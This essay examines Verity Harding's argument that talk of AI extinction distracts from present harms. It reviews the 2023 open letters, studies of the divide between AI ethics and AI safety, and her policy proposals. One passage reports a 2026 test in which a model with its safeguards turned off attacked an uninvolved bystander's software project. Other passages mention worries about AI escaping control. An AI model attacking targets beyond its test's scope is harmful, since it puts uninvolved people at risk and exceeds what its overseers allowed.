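# Verity Harding on the division between AI ethics and AI safety

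## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, and Harding's career in AI policy

Verity Harding was Google DeepMind's first global head of public policy and now works at the University of Cambridge. She thinks the harms AI causes now and will cause over the next decade deserve more attention than the possibility that it will wipe out humanity. In *Beware the Squirrel* (Harding, 2023), she called fears of extinction a distraction from "the real problems". In the passages quoted in *[Linkpost] Beware the Squirrel by Verity Harding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she argued that money is limited and that funders who put extinction first leave less for more urgent work, but she did not call research on extinction pointless.

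Her essay is part of an older dispute between two research communities. People in AI ethics work on harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and worse working conditions. People in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Much of their concern is with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

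### What the two communities study

The mathematician Olle Häggström places himself mostly on the safety side. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) says the two fields differ mainly in emphasis, since both concern how AI affects society and how to make the outcome good. In practice, they come from different intellectual traditions and use different tools.

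Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Researchers in the field audit systems already in use, try to establish which people and institutions are responsible for harm, and try to give affected groups a say in design. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru investigated whether commercial programs that classify people's gender work better for some groups than for others. The field's two largest peer-reviewed conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018.

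AI safety goes back to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more capable than people. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of these concerns into five engineering problems. A typical one, "scalable oversight", is how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Researchers attack their own models to provoke failures (red-teaming), try to understand a model's internal workings (interpretability), and design safeguards that should hold even if the model misbehaves. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats existential risk as a moral priority.

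AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to it alone. To compare the two literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) took 1,770 ethics papers from the FAccT and AIES proceedings. For safety, they had to extend an existing collection with papers from individual researchers and 35 labs. The labs include companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind), nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Safety researchers also publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, which affects any count of the literature.

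The terms used in the dispute also cause confusion. People often call the ethics agenda "near-term" and the safety agenda "long-term", but Häggström would drop both labels because many experts now expect the critical breakthroughs within years rather than decades. The word "safety" is more confusing still. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by Jacqueline Harding of Stanford (not Verity Harding) and Kirk-Giannini, starts from a simple definition that counts any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, which would include most of AI ethics. The paper argues that safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their field in ways that do not fit so broad a definition. Verity Harding also uses the word in its ordinary sense, as when she writes of technology companies' "ethics and safety teams" working on issues other than existential risk.

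### The public statements of 2023

The tension was several years old when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, brought it to the newspapers. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures.

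The letter's first footnote cited, among other research, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), the four researchers listed on the paper, objected within days in a reply published on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They listed three present harms that they said the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data; a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the supply of information; and the concentration of power in a few hands. They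 wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The reply is partly unfair to the letter. The signatories did ask whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and they worried about jobs, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and wanted liability for harm caused by AI. But the letter does not mention exploited workers or stolen data, and its most striking passages are about nonhuman minds replacing humanity. The two groups shared several policy requests but disagreed about their purpose.

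Harding's essay appeared on 17 May, after the pause letter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories, among them OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim, three leaders of Harding's former employer, Google DeepMind, also signed.

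Some people refused to choose between AI ethics and AI safety. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, shared it and cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study that wanted urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future hazards. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute itself and the youth group Encode Justice issued a joint letter asking for three US policies to address current and future harms.

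### How rarely the two groups write together

Public arguments are poor evidence of how researchers behave at work, so Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

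Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords by the total number of matching keywords. They classed papers that scored 1 as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and those in between as mixed (609, or 9.5%). They scored authors in the same way, based on their papers, and included in the network only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set.

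The headline result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. These percentages are consistent if every link is counted as within safety, within ethics or between the two. For every 100 links between the fields, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, would be within a field. But this count has no separate category for mixed authors, who have used the vocabulary of both fields and make up 51% of the regular authors in the network. The figure is therefore good evidence that one-sided researchers mostly collaborate within their own side, but weaker evidence that the whole population splits in two.

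Roytburg and Miller also asked how much of the contact depends on a few individuals. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors appear in 88.1% of these chains and the best-connected 1% in 58.0%. (In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging to 5% of *papers*, but in the detailed results they count authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, the shares were still 86.4% and 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the way academics ordinarily collaborate, with a few prolific people linking everyone else, and only a little comes from the divide.

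A more robust measure is how many safety–ethics pairs are linked within five steps of co-authorship. The share is 16.9%, against 21.5% when the labels are random, so the gap is real but moderate. The study also leaves out preprints, where much AI safety research first appears, and counts only joint papers, so two groups could read and cite each other closely without the study detecting it.

### Are there really two camps?

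Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think there are many more than two groups, which a method that sorts every paper by safety words and ethics words cannot detect. They call the usual picture a caricature, in which one camp cares about social injustice, sees the causes as social and rejects the hype, while the other cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical and believes the hype. People disagree on many questions about AI, and someone's answer to one is a poor guide to their answers to the rest. These questions include whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, whether AI companies concentrate power undemocratically, and whether anyone can steer the technology at all.

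Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, signed the extinction statement but then wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that he did not believe AI threatened human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI's risks to those of pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought worth taking seriously without panic. An ethics lead at Google Photos also signed, as did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the 2026 comparison of the two literatures. *AI Risks* (2023), a later post on the same blog, said the factions in the dispute were motivated partly by business interests, which neither camp's label covers.

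Bristow and colleagues treat the disagreement as real and trace much of it to one question of fact, which is how likely it is that someone will build autonomous systems that people cannot control. Researchers on the safety side generally think this will become possible if development continues, while those on the ethics side think the chance is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in values. Safety researchers tend to count the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. Bristow and colleagues worry that when people sort themselves into teams around such differences, it becomes easier to stereotype opponents and harder to find anyone both sides trust, as happened over climate change and Covid-19. This is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's results, because researchers can hold a wide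 range of opinions and still mostly write papers with people from their own conferences.

### Competition for attention and money

Häggström finds it odd that two fields with such similar goals should quarrel, and he attributes this to real or perceived competition for attention and resources. Ethics researchers complain that talk of catastrophe takes up all the attention, a distraction argument that Harding also makes. Häggström had expected safety researchers to make the same complaint about ethics, but he found that they mostly did not. Calls for the other side to leave the debate came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

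That asymmetry may not reflect as well on AI safety as it seems to, because a well-funded group has little need to ask anyone to be quiet. Bristow and colleagues collected grievances from ethics researchers, including that people in AI safety dismiss their concerns as "pet issues" and that companies punished staff for raising them. Roytburg and Miller add a complaint that safety researchers make about ethics, which is that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

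Whether concern about AI safety crowds out AI ethics is an empirical question. If the money and attention available for AI's effects on society are fixed, any gain for safety comes at the expense of ethics. If alarm about extinction makes the public care more about AI in general, the total grows and ethics may benefit. Häggström cites two early tests but calls neither conclusive. Grunewald looked at several indicators of attention and resources after the letters of spring 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year, though much else was happening, including ChatGPT's popularity. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns then gave more support to tackling ethics problems. These results still put the burden of proof on anyone who is certain of the harm, as Harding was when she wrote that the contest for funding is zero-sum.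 However, neither test quite addresses her version of the claim, which concerns grants from philanthropists and governments to independent researchers more than headlines or public sympathy.

### Harding's career

Harding advised the UK's Deputy Prime Minister, with a focus on national security, before she moved into technology, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*. She took the DeepMind policy post in April 2016, a month after the company's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and left a couple of years before she wrote her 2023 essay. At DeepMind she co-founded the policy, ethics and socio-technical teams, as well as the Partnership on AI, an independent body with members from several sectors. She also had to "deal with the Effective Altruists", whom she describes as dominant in AI safety circles, so her impatience with them predates ChatGPT. At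 Cambridge she directs the AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO), part of the Bennett School, and in 2024 she published *AI Needs You*, a book about how the public can shape the technology. She also runs a consultancy, Formation Advisory, which advises chief executives and public figures on AI strategy. Verity Harding's *Biography*, on her own website, describes its clients only as leading companies and public leaders, so a reader cannot tell whether any of them builds AI.

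## Harding's case against talk of human extinction, and the replies to it

In April 2024 Harding explained her objection to talk of human extinction on a podcast from the password-manager company 1Password. *Who's responsible for AI?* (Marshall, 2024) published the highlights. Harding called conversations about AI causing extinction "very unhelpful" because they tend to obscure both more pressing concerns and the technology's "more exciting potential". She wanted people to worry about more realistic things, and named bias, accountability, security and safety in the ordinary sense. When she started at DeepMind, she had already hoped to move the conversation towards AI as a tool and away from the Terminator and Skynet, the killer robot and hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films.

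Harding claims that AI will not cause human extinction, that talking about extinction distracts people from more important things, and that AI still deserves serious attention. A person could accept either of the first two claims and reject the other. For example, someone who thinks extinction quite possible could still find the current conversation about it harmful. Harding gives much better reasons for some of these claims than for others.

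### Why she does not expect extinction

Harding's forecast is the least supported part of her case. She told 1Password "I don't think that it will cause human extinction", but gave no argument about what advanced systems could or could not do. Her confidence comes from history, because she thinks people have managed great technological change before and can do so again. In her view, the technology industry lacks humility and treats everything it does as the first of its kind. According to Princeton University Press's description of her book *AI Needs You*, she also rejects the popular comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. She discussed that comparison in late 2024 in *Why AI Is Not the Manhattan Project*, an episode of the podcast Life With Machines. The show's newsletter, *Democracy, A.I., Election, Oh My!*, presented the episode as a discussion of whether such comparisons do more harm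 than good.

The book's examples, the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, are decent evidence that governments can write rules for a new technology in time, but much weaker evidence about extinction. Historians could never find a case in which humanity died out, however high the odds once were, because nobody would be left to study it. Rockets, fertility treatment and computer networks also had no goals of their own, unlike the uncontrollable autonomous systems that AI safety researchers worry about.

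One of Harding's examples, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, may count against her. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, her summary of the book, she writes that the threat of nuclear war was "all too real" when the Cold War powers agreed the treaty. She told the University of Cambridge that the negotiations had stopped nuclear weapons from orbiting overhead. The negotiators presumably acted because they had thought hard about a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

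Harding's objection to talk of extinction is also in some tension with her belief in democracy. In the 1Password interview, she says there is "no right and wrong answer" about what should concern people, and that lacking technical knowledge doesn't make a person's opinion less valid. Shortly afterwards, she says that extinction is not "an appropriate way to think about" AI. She can consistently defend people's right to an opinion she considers mistaken. But if many voters came to fear extinction, politicians would, by her own principle, have to listen to them.

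Harding told 1Password that doubting extinction does not reduce the need to pay attention to AI's power. Her reason comes from her time at Google, where she concluded that AI would make every subject she cared about in technology policy "immeasurably better or worse", depending on how people managed it. She therefore differs from critics who regard AI mainly as hype. In her summary of the book, she says she is comfortable with AI recommending a television programme but would be much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer. On this view, much of the danger depends on where people choose to use AI.

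### The harms she puts first

Harding worries about bias because she thinks people build their own flaws into AI. She also worries that deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video, could interfere with democracy and undermine truth. She says she and others warned of this before ChatGPT and saw little response.

Much of Harding's career has involved surveillance, though she doesn't name it on the list she gave 1Password. As an adviser to Nick Clegg, then the UK's Deputy Prime Minister, she worked on legislation to update the security services' powers for the digital age, which many people opposed as government overreach. Edward Snowden disclosed the surveillance of internet users after she left government and before she joined Google. There she ran security policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and spent much of her time explaining digital privacy and civil liberties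 to politicians. *AI Needs You* includes a chapter called "Trust and Terror", about the internet after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Her record suggests that she counts surveillance among AI's serious dangers, and that "security" on her list covers more than hacking.

Her time in national security may also explain why she is willing to discuss military subjects. In the University of Cambridge's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023), she named lethal autonomous weapons as one of the "worst abuses" of AI. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. She wanted countries to reject them together and people to build human rights into the technology. Her ranking therefore puts harms that governments and companies can already cause, including killing by AI weapons, above the possibility that AI itself will destroy humanity.

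The obvious gap in Harding's case is labour. She does not discuss jobs or working conditions in the 1Password or Cambridge interviews, or in her long WIRED interview, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026). Gebru and colleagues, by contrast, put the exploitation of workers first in their reply to the pause letter. The omission is a little surprising because Harding wants AI policy to start from ordinary people's concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, and lists disruption to employment first among its examples, ahead of unstable relationships and poor mental health.

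Some critics of extinction talk would also object to Harding's ranking, because a list headed by bias and accountability could still reflect the priorities of London and California. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on global digital rules, accuses wealthy parties in the global North of trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring actual suffering. But it also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate for the global South, where false information had done damage in places such as Kenya before large language models arrived.

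Most of Harding's priorities belong to AI ethics, which suggests that her sympathies lie there. But in the 1Password, Cambridge and WIRED interviews, she does not describe AI ethics and AI safety as two communities, take a side between them or ask them to reconcile.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

The distraction argument was common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, gave one of the few explanations of how the distraction might work. People and institutions have limited attention, and people copy one another in deciding what to attend to, so a dramatic subject can pull a whole society's attention towards it. (Agüera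 y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so people at AI companies make the distraction argument too.)

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the results they like.

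Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with their opening text, about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias, or AI's benefits, depending on the group. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. If the distraction argument is right, people who have just read about extinction should give lower ratings to immediate harms.

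The extinction headlines mostly did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised, rather than lowered, ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. But the second effect shrank to 0.12 points in the third experiment and was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing.

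One result did favour Harding. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (0.051, against 0.05). In the third experiment, which was larger, each person rated every outcome instead of one of each kind. The difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which chance could easily produce. There may still be a small distraction effect on some measures, but nobody has found a consistent one.

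People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses worried them most. They rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, even though they were told to assume that the harm had happened. It is hard to believe that people consider a catastrophe for humanity no worse than biased software, so the ten-point scale is probably a crude measure of how much each outcome matters to them.

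Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages on 1,063 people, give Harding partial support. They found that campaigns about existential risk had not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the threat to their own lives. This is a good reason to campaign on nearer harms, as Harding would, but it also weakens her argument that talk of extinction is a distraction, because a message that most people dismiss is unlikely to distract them from other issues.

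### Politicians, editors and funders

However, Harding worries not only about the public but also about how politicians, the press and funders use their time and money, and the Zurich experiments cannot settle that. A participant can rate bias and extinction as equally worrying, but a minister with one free afternoon or an editor with one front page has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so their experiments could not detect whether stories about extinction displace stories about biased software in real newspapers. They also measured opinions just after people had read a few items, whereas the coverage Harding dislikes went on for months.

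Hoes put the conclusion more carefully than the paper's title does. In a University of Zurich announcement, she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Gilardi added that public debate should not be "either-or".

Politicians' actions in 2023 gave Harding's argument mixed support. Talk of human extinction had reached the White House and Downing Street by the time the UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk dealt with misuse of the most advanced systems, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and loss of control over them. Only one dealt with harms to society such as unfairness and threats to democracy, which is roughly the imbalance Harding feared. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered discrimination, privacy, fraud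 and job losses at length. The House of Lords also made her argument, calling apocalyptic fears exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

Harding says politicians were already ignoring warnings about deepfakes before ChatGPT, and so before extinction became a regular news story. Something else must explain that neglect, perhaps the slowness of legislatures or the lack of technical knowledge that she noticed among politicians when she was an adviser. She could answer that talk of extinction did harm later, by using up the attention that politicians were finally ready to give. That is plausible, but to show it she would need an example of a measure against present harms that governments dropped or delayed because they were busy with extinction.

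The Effective Altruism Forum post quoted Harding's complaint about funding from her 2023 essay. Early figures do not show AI ethics losing funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years. That was about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work centred on AI's present harms. These figures do not show what ethics groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction, and foundations are slow to change their priorities.

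The disagreement over distraction is largely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, so better data on attention or money would not fully settle it. Such data can show that one subject gained and another lost, but the shift is a distraction only if Harding's forecast is roughly right. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, moving some attention from bias to extinction would be sensible, and people who work on bias would have reason to complain but only a weak argument against the change.

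### Her forecast and the events of 2026

Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Harding's former company, Google DeepMind, disagrees with Harding about whether to discuss extinction at all. Ibrahim signed the 2023 statement on extinction. When asked in August 2026 for the odds, she said "It's not zero", and that anything more precise would be a guess. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) reports that she also said it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk".

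Ibrahim's estimate does not contradict Harding's, because a person can say "I don't think it will happen" about something with a 1% chance, and "not zero" covers everything from one in a billion upwards. The two women disagree about what to do about a risk of unknown size. The title *Big bang, low bar* summarises the usual reply to Harding, that the worse the possible outcome, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. With about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would mean eight million deaths on average. Other well-known figures are far less reassuring, and Royle cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% within three decades.

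If nobody can say whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion, this reasoning can justify almost any amount of concern, or almost none, which helps Harding's case. She also believes the big laboratories gain power by describing their technology as uniquely dangerous, and she can point out that Ibrahim works for a company with a stake in how people see AI. But Ibrahim does not seem to be promoting fear. She told Fortune that she would rather people focus on using technology "as a tool to maximize human potential", which is very close to how Harding talks.

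Some insiders are more alarmed than Harding. Queally (2026) reported for Common Dreams that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after warning that AI companies cared too much about winning and too little about "superhuman systems" that could escape control. He said people in the industry had legitimate fears that such systems "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, soon talked about the resignation. Coxon's departure is good evidence that he believes the danger is real, because people seldom give up such jobs lightly, but it is little evidence of how likely the danger is. His knowledge of current systems is more recent than Harding's, though. According to Khalili, she briefed politicians for DeepMind between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

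AI models' actual behavior is more informative than their makers' fears. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking, so the conditions differed from those ordinary customers get.

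The incident fits Harding's list of realistic worries, since it involved a security breach and raises the question of who is accountable to a bystander attacked by a model. It fits less well with her picture of AI as a tool, because tools don't choose their own targets. AI safety researchers have long warned that training may not reliably give a system the aims its makers intended.

Still, the attack is a long way from evidence that AI will end humanity. Besides being willing to do harm, a system would have to gain enough resources to threaten everyone, keep going while governments and companies tried to stop it, and defeat defenders who had AI of their own. This model attacked one project, and its testers could replay the episode afterwards to find out why. The incident makes one step in the argument for existential risk more believable, that models sometimes act against people's interests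 in ways nobody wanted. It provides very little evidence about whether such a model could overpower the people around it.

None of this appears to have changed Harding's mind, although her most recent long interview, with WIRED in early June 2026, took place before Ibrahim's remark, Coxon's resignation and the institute's test. In September 2025 she promoted her paperback on Bluesky with a quotation from the economist Jason Furman, who had praised the book as an alternative to "doomerism and blind optimism". By June 2026 she was applying the word "distracts" to a different target. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her as saying that the idea of a race between the US and China "distracts us from the potential for AI to solve shared challenges". When Khalili asked her in the WIRED interview where the present course would lead, she described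 excessive government control, less safe systems and small countries forced to follow one superpower or the other, but did not mention extinction.

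## Whether Harding's proposals could join the two agendas

Harding does not call for AI ethics and AI safety to reconcile in the published excerpts of her 2023 essay, her summary of *AI Needs You*, or her interviews. The idea that her proposals could bring the two together is therefore an inference from what she has built and recommended.

Harding comes closest to discussing both fields in the essay passages quoted in *Linkpost*. There she wants philanthropists and governments to support independent "AI ethics and safety research" as a check on the power of the largest technology companies. Researchers in either field could agree with that, even if they reject her view that the two fields compete for the same money.

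### The Partnership on AI and DeepMind's ethics unit

Harding has done more to put the two subjects side by side by founding organisations than by writing. The Partnership on AI, which she co-founded, brings companies together with universities and campaign groups. According to its *About Us* page, AI researchers from Apple, Amazon, DeepMind and Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft led its creation in late 2016, and six board members from non-profit organisations joined in 2017. How much of the programme Harding designed herself is unclear.

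That programme covered safety as well as fairness and labour. Data & Society (2017), a research institute that joined that May, listed seven themes, including safety-critical AI, fair and accountable AI, and the effects of AI on work. The American Civil Liberties Union and OpenAI were already partners. The AI safety writer Nick Bostrom publicly welcomed the Partnership.

However, "safety-critical AI" was a narrower subject than AI safety. The Partnership's description covered fields such as healthcare and transport, where a faulty system can kill people. Some of the language would have been familiar to AI safety researchers. The Partnership wanted systems to be "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect, and it listed "containment" among good practices. But the description did not mention a system escaping human control.

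The Partnership on AI set up separate working groups on safety, fairness and labour, according to its *Working Group Charters*. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, co-chaired the safety group with Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft, so a civil-liberties organisation helped lead it. The partnership's *Research, Publications & Initiatives* lists a set of case studies on labour and a report on software that estimates risk in the American criminal justice system, both of which belong to AI ethics. The report found serious shortcomings and set ten requirements for places that want to use such software.

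According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, the Partnership on AI later treated "AI safety, fairness, and transparency" as one of its four areas of work. By 2026 it listed AI safety as a separate programme, next to labour and inclusive research. One organisation has thus covered both subjects for about a decade. Evidence that the organisation changed how the two communities regard each other is harder to find, and the public quarrel of 2023 broke out more than six years after its founding. The Partnership also depends partly on membership fees from companies, which makes it an awkward place to settle complaints about them.

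Harding also co-founded DeepMind's research and ethics unit in 2017, according to her University of Cambridge biography. Such a unit can influence a product before its release, which outsiders can rarely do, but it works for the company it may need to criticise. Harding made the best argument against relying on such units in her essay, where she wrote that even thoughtful companies give them a fraction of what they give the teams building AI.

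### Who should decide what AI is for

In *AI Needs You*, Harding proposes that the public and elected politicians, as well as technologists, should decide what AI is for. She starts from the claim that all technology is political. In her summary, she explains that politics and culture determine whose work gets funded and how a society receives and regulates the result. If the purpose of AI is a political choice, people who know how to build it have no special right to make that choice.

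According to her publisher's description of the book, Harding wants democratically chosen values to shape AI so that it is peaceful in intent, accepts limits, puts purpose before profit, and is rooted in public trust. Someone worried about police surveillance and someone worried about AI escaping human control could both support these aims and still disagree about every actual decision.

The method is more familiar to ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers and found that ethics researchers often bring affected people into their studies, while safety researchers almost never do. A safety researcher might reasonably object that the public can say how much risk it will accept but cannot tell whether a model would deceive its testers. Harding does want scientists involved, and her example of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) shows how experts and non-experts can divide the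 work.

### The Warnock inquiry

The first baby conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. Doctors fertilised an egg in a laboratory and moved the embryo to the womb, a process that often left spare embryos. *Infertility*, a chapter of Graham's (2021) biography of the philosopher Mary Warnock, describes how the British government asked her in 1982 to chair a committee on the social, ethical and legal questions about IVF and to recommend safeguards.

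Warnock's inquiry was broader than a panel of scientists, but it fell far short of Harding's "place for all of us at the table". Warnock herself knew almost no biology. Her committee included the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, the gynaecologist Josephine Barnes, a former editor of the journal *Nature*, a psychiatrist, the Catholic neurologist John Marshall, a family doctor who was also an agony aunt, and two social workers. Health department officials proposed the members, and Warnock had one candidate removed because he gave her "the creeps". Churches, medical colleges and campaigners sent about 400 responses, which Warnock found so repetitive that she struggled to stay awake. One member, David Davies, asked people at Women's Institutes and youth training schemes what they thought.

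The committee agreed unanimously that IVF should continue in licensed clinics, but it was divided over research on embryos. Most attempts at IVF failed, and doctors said they could not improve it without research. Marshall and many religious groups held that an embryo might already be a human being, and that nobody had a right to experiment on it.

In November 1983 McLaren gave the committee a paper, "Where to draw the line". She explained that the primitive streak, the cells from which the nervous system will develop, appears about 14 days after fertilisation, and argued that an embryo could not feel pain before then. The committee chose to count days because people could argue about whether an embryo had reached a given stage. Warnock said, "Everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). When the geneticist David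 Galton objected that it was ridiculous to make a criminal of someone who studied a 16-day embryo, Warnock compared the rule to a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, which drivers accept even though it is also arbitrary.

A majority backed the limit in December 1983. The final report of July 1984 contained three notes of dissent. Marshall and the two social workers opposed all research on embryos, four other members opposed creating embryos only for research, and two opposed the committee's position on surrogacy. Graham calculates that nearly half the committee rejected at least one of the recommendations on embryos.

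Many peers and almost all the bishops who spoke attacked the report in the House of Lords that October. An interim regulator started work quickly, but the government took until 1987 to publish its plans for a full law and until November 1989 to introduce a bill. By then opinion among peers had shifted, and John Habgood, the Archbishop of York, supported Warnock. The bill nearly failed in the Commons over amendments about abortion, but it became law in 1990 with the 14-day limit. The committee had also recommended that the permanent regulator have a lay chair and a lay majority, so that neither scientists nor churches could take it over.

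The debate over embryo research went on for six years after Warnock's inquiry, although one admirer of Harding told the Lords in January 2026 that Warnock's team had managed "to settle the debate" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). The speaker recommended the inquiry as a model for AI, and also noted that scientists in the 1980s could keep human embryos alive for only a couple of days. The 14-day limit therefore did not restrict their work at first. Laboratories can now grow embryos past 14 days, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Regulate to innovate* points out, so there is pressure to change the rule, and one bioethicist wants 28 days. If the same holds for AI, governments will find it much easier to agree on a limit before companies reach it than afterwards.

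Exeter Cathedral's *Book Review* of *AI Needs You* also questions the example because it comes from a single country, while AI is a global industry, and because Britain took a long time to legislate. The Act came twelve years after Brown's birth. AI companies now release several major models a year, so the interim regulator may be a better precedent for AI than the Act.

### Backing one policy for different reasons

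Warnock succeeded without persuading everyone that early embryos lack moral standing. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend a similar approach for people concerned with near-term AI risks and those concerned with long-term ones. They borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy without resolving their deeper disagreement. Such agreements suit cases where the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem cannot wait. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

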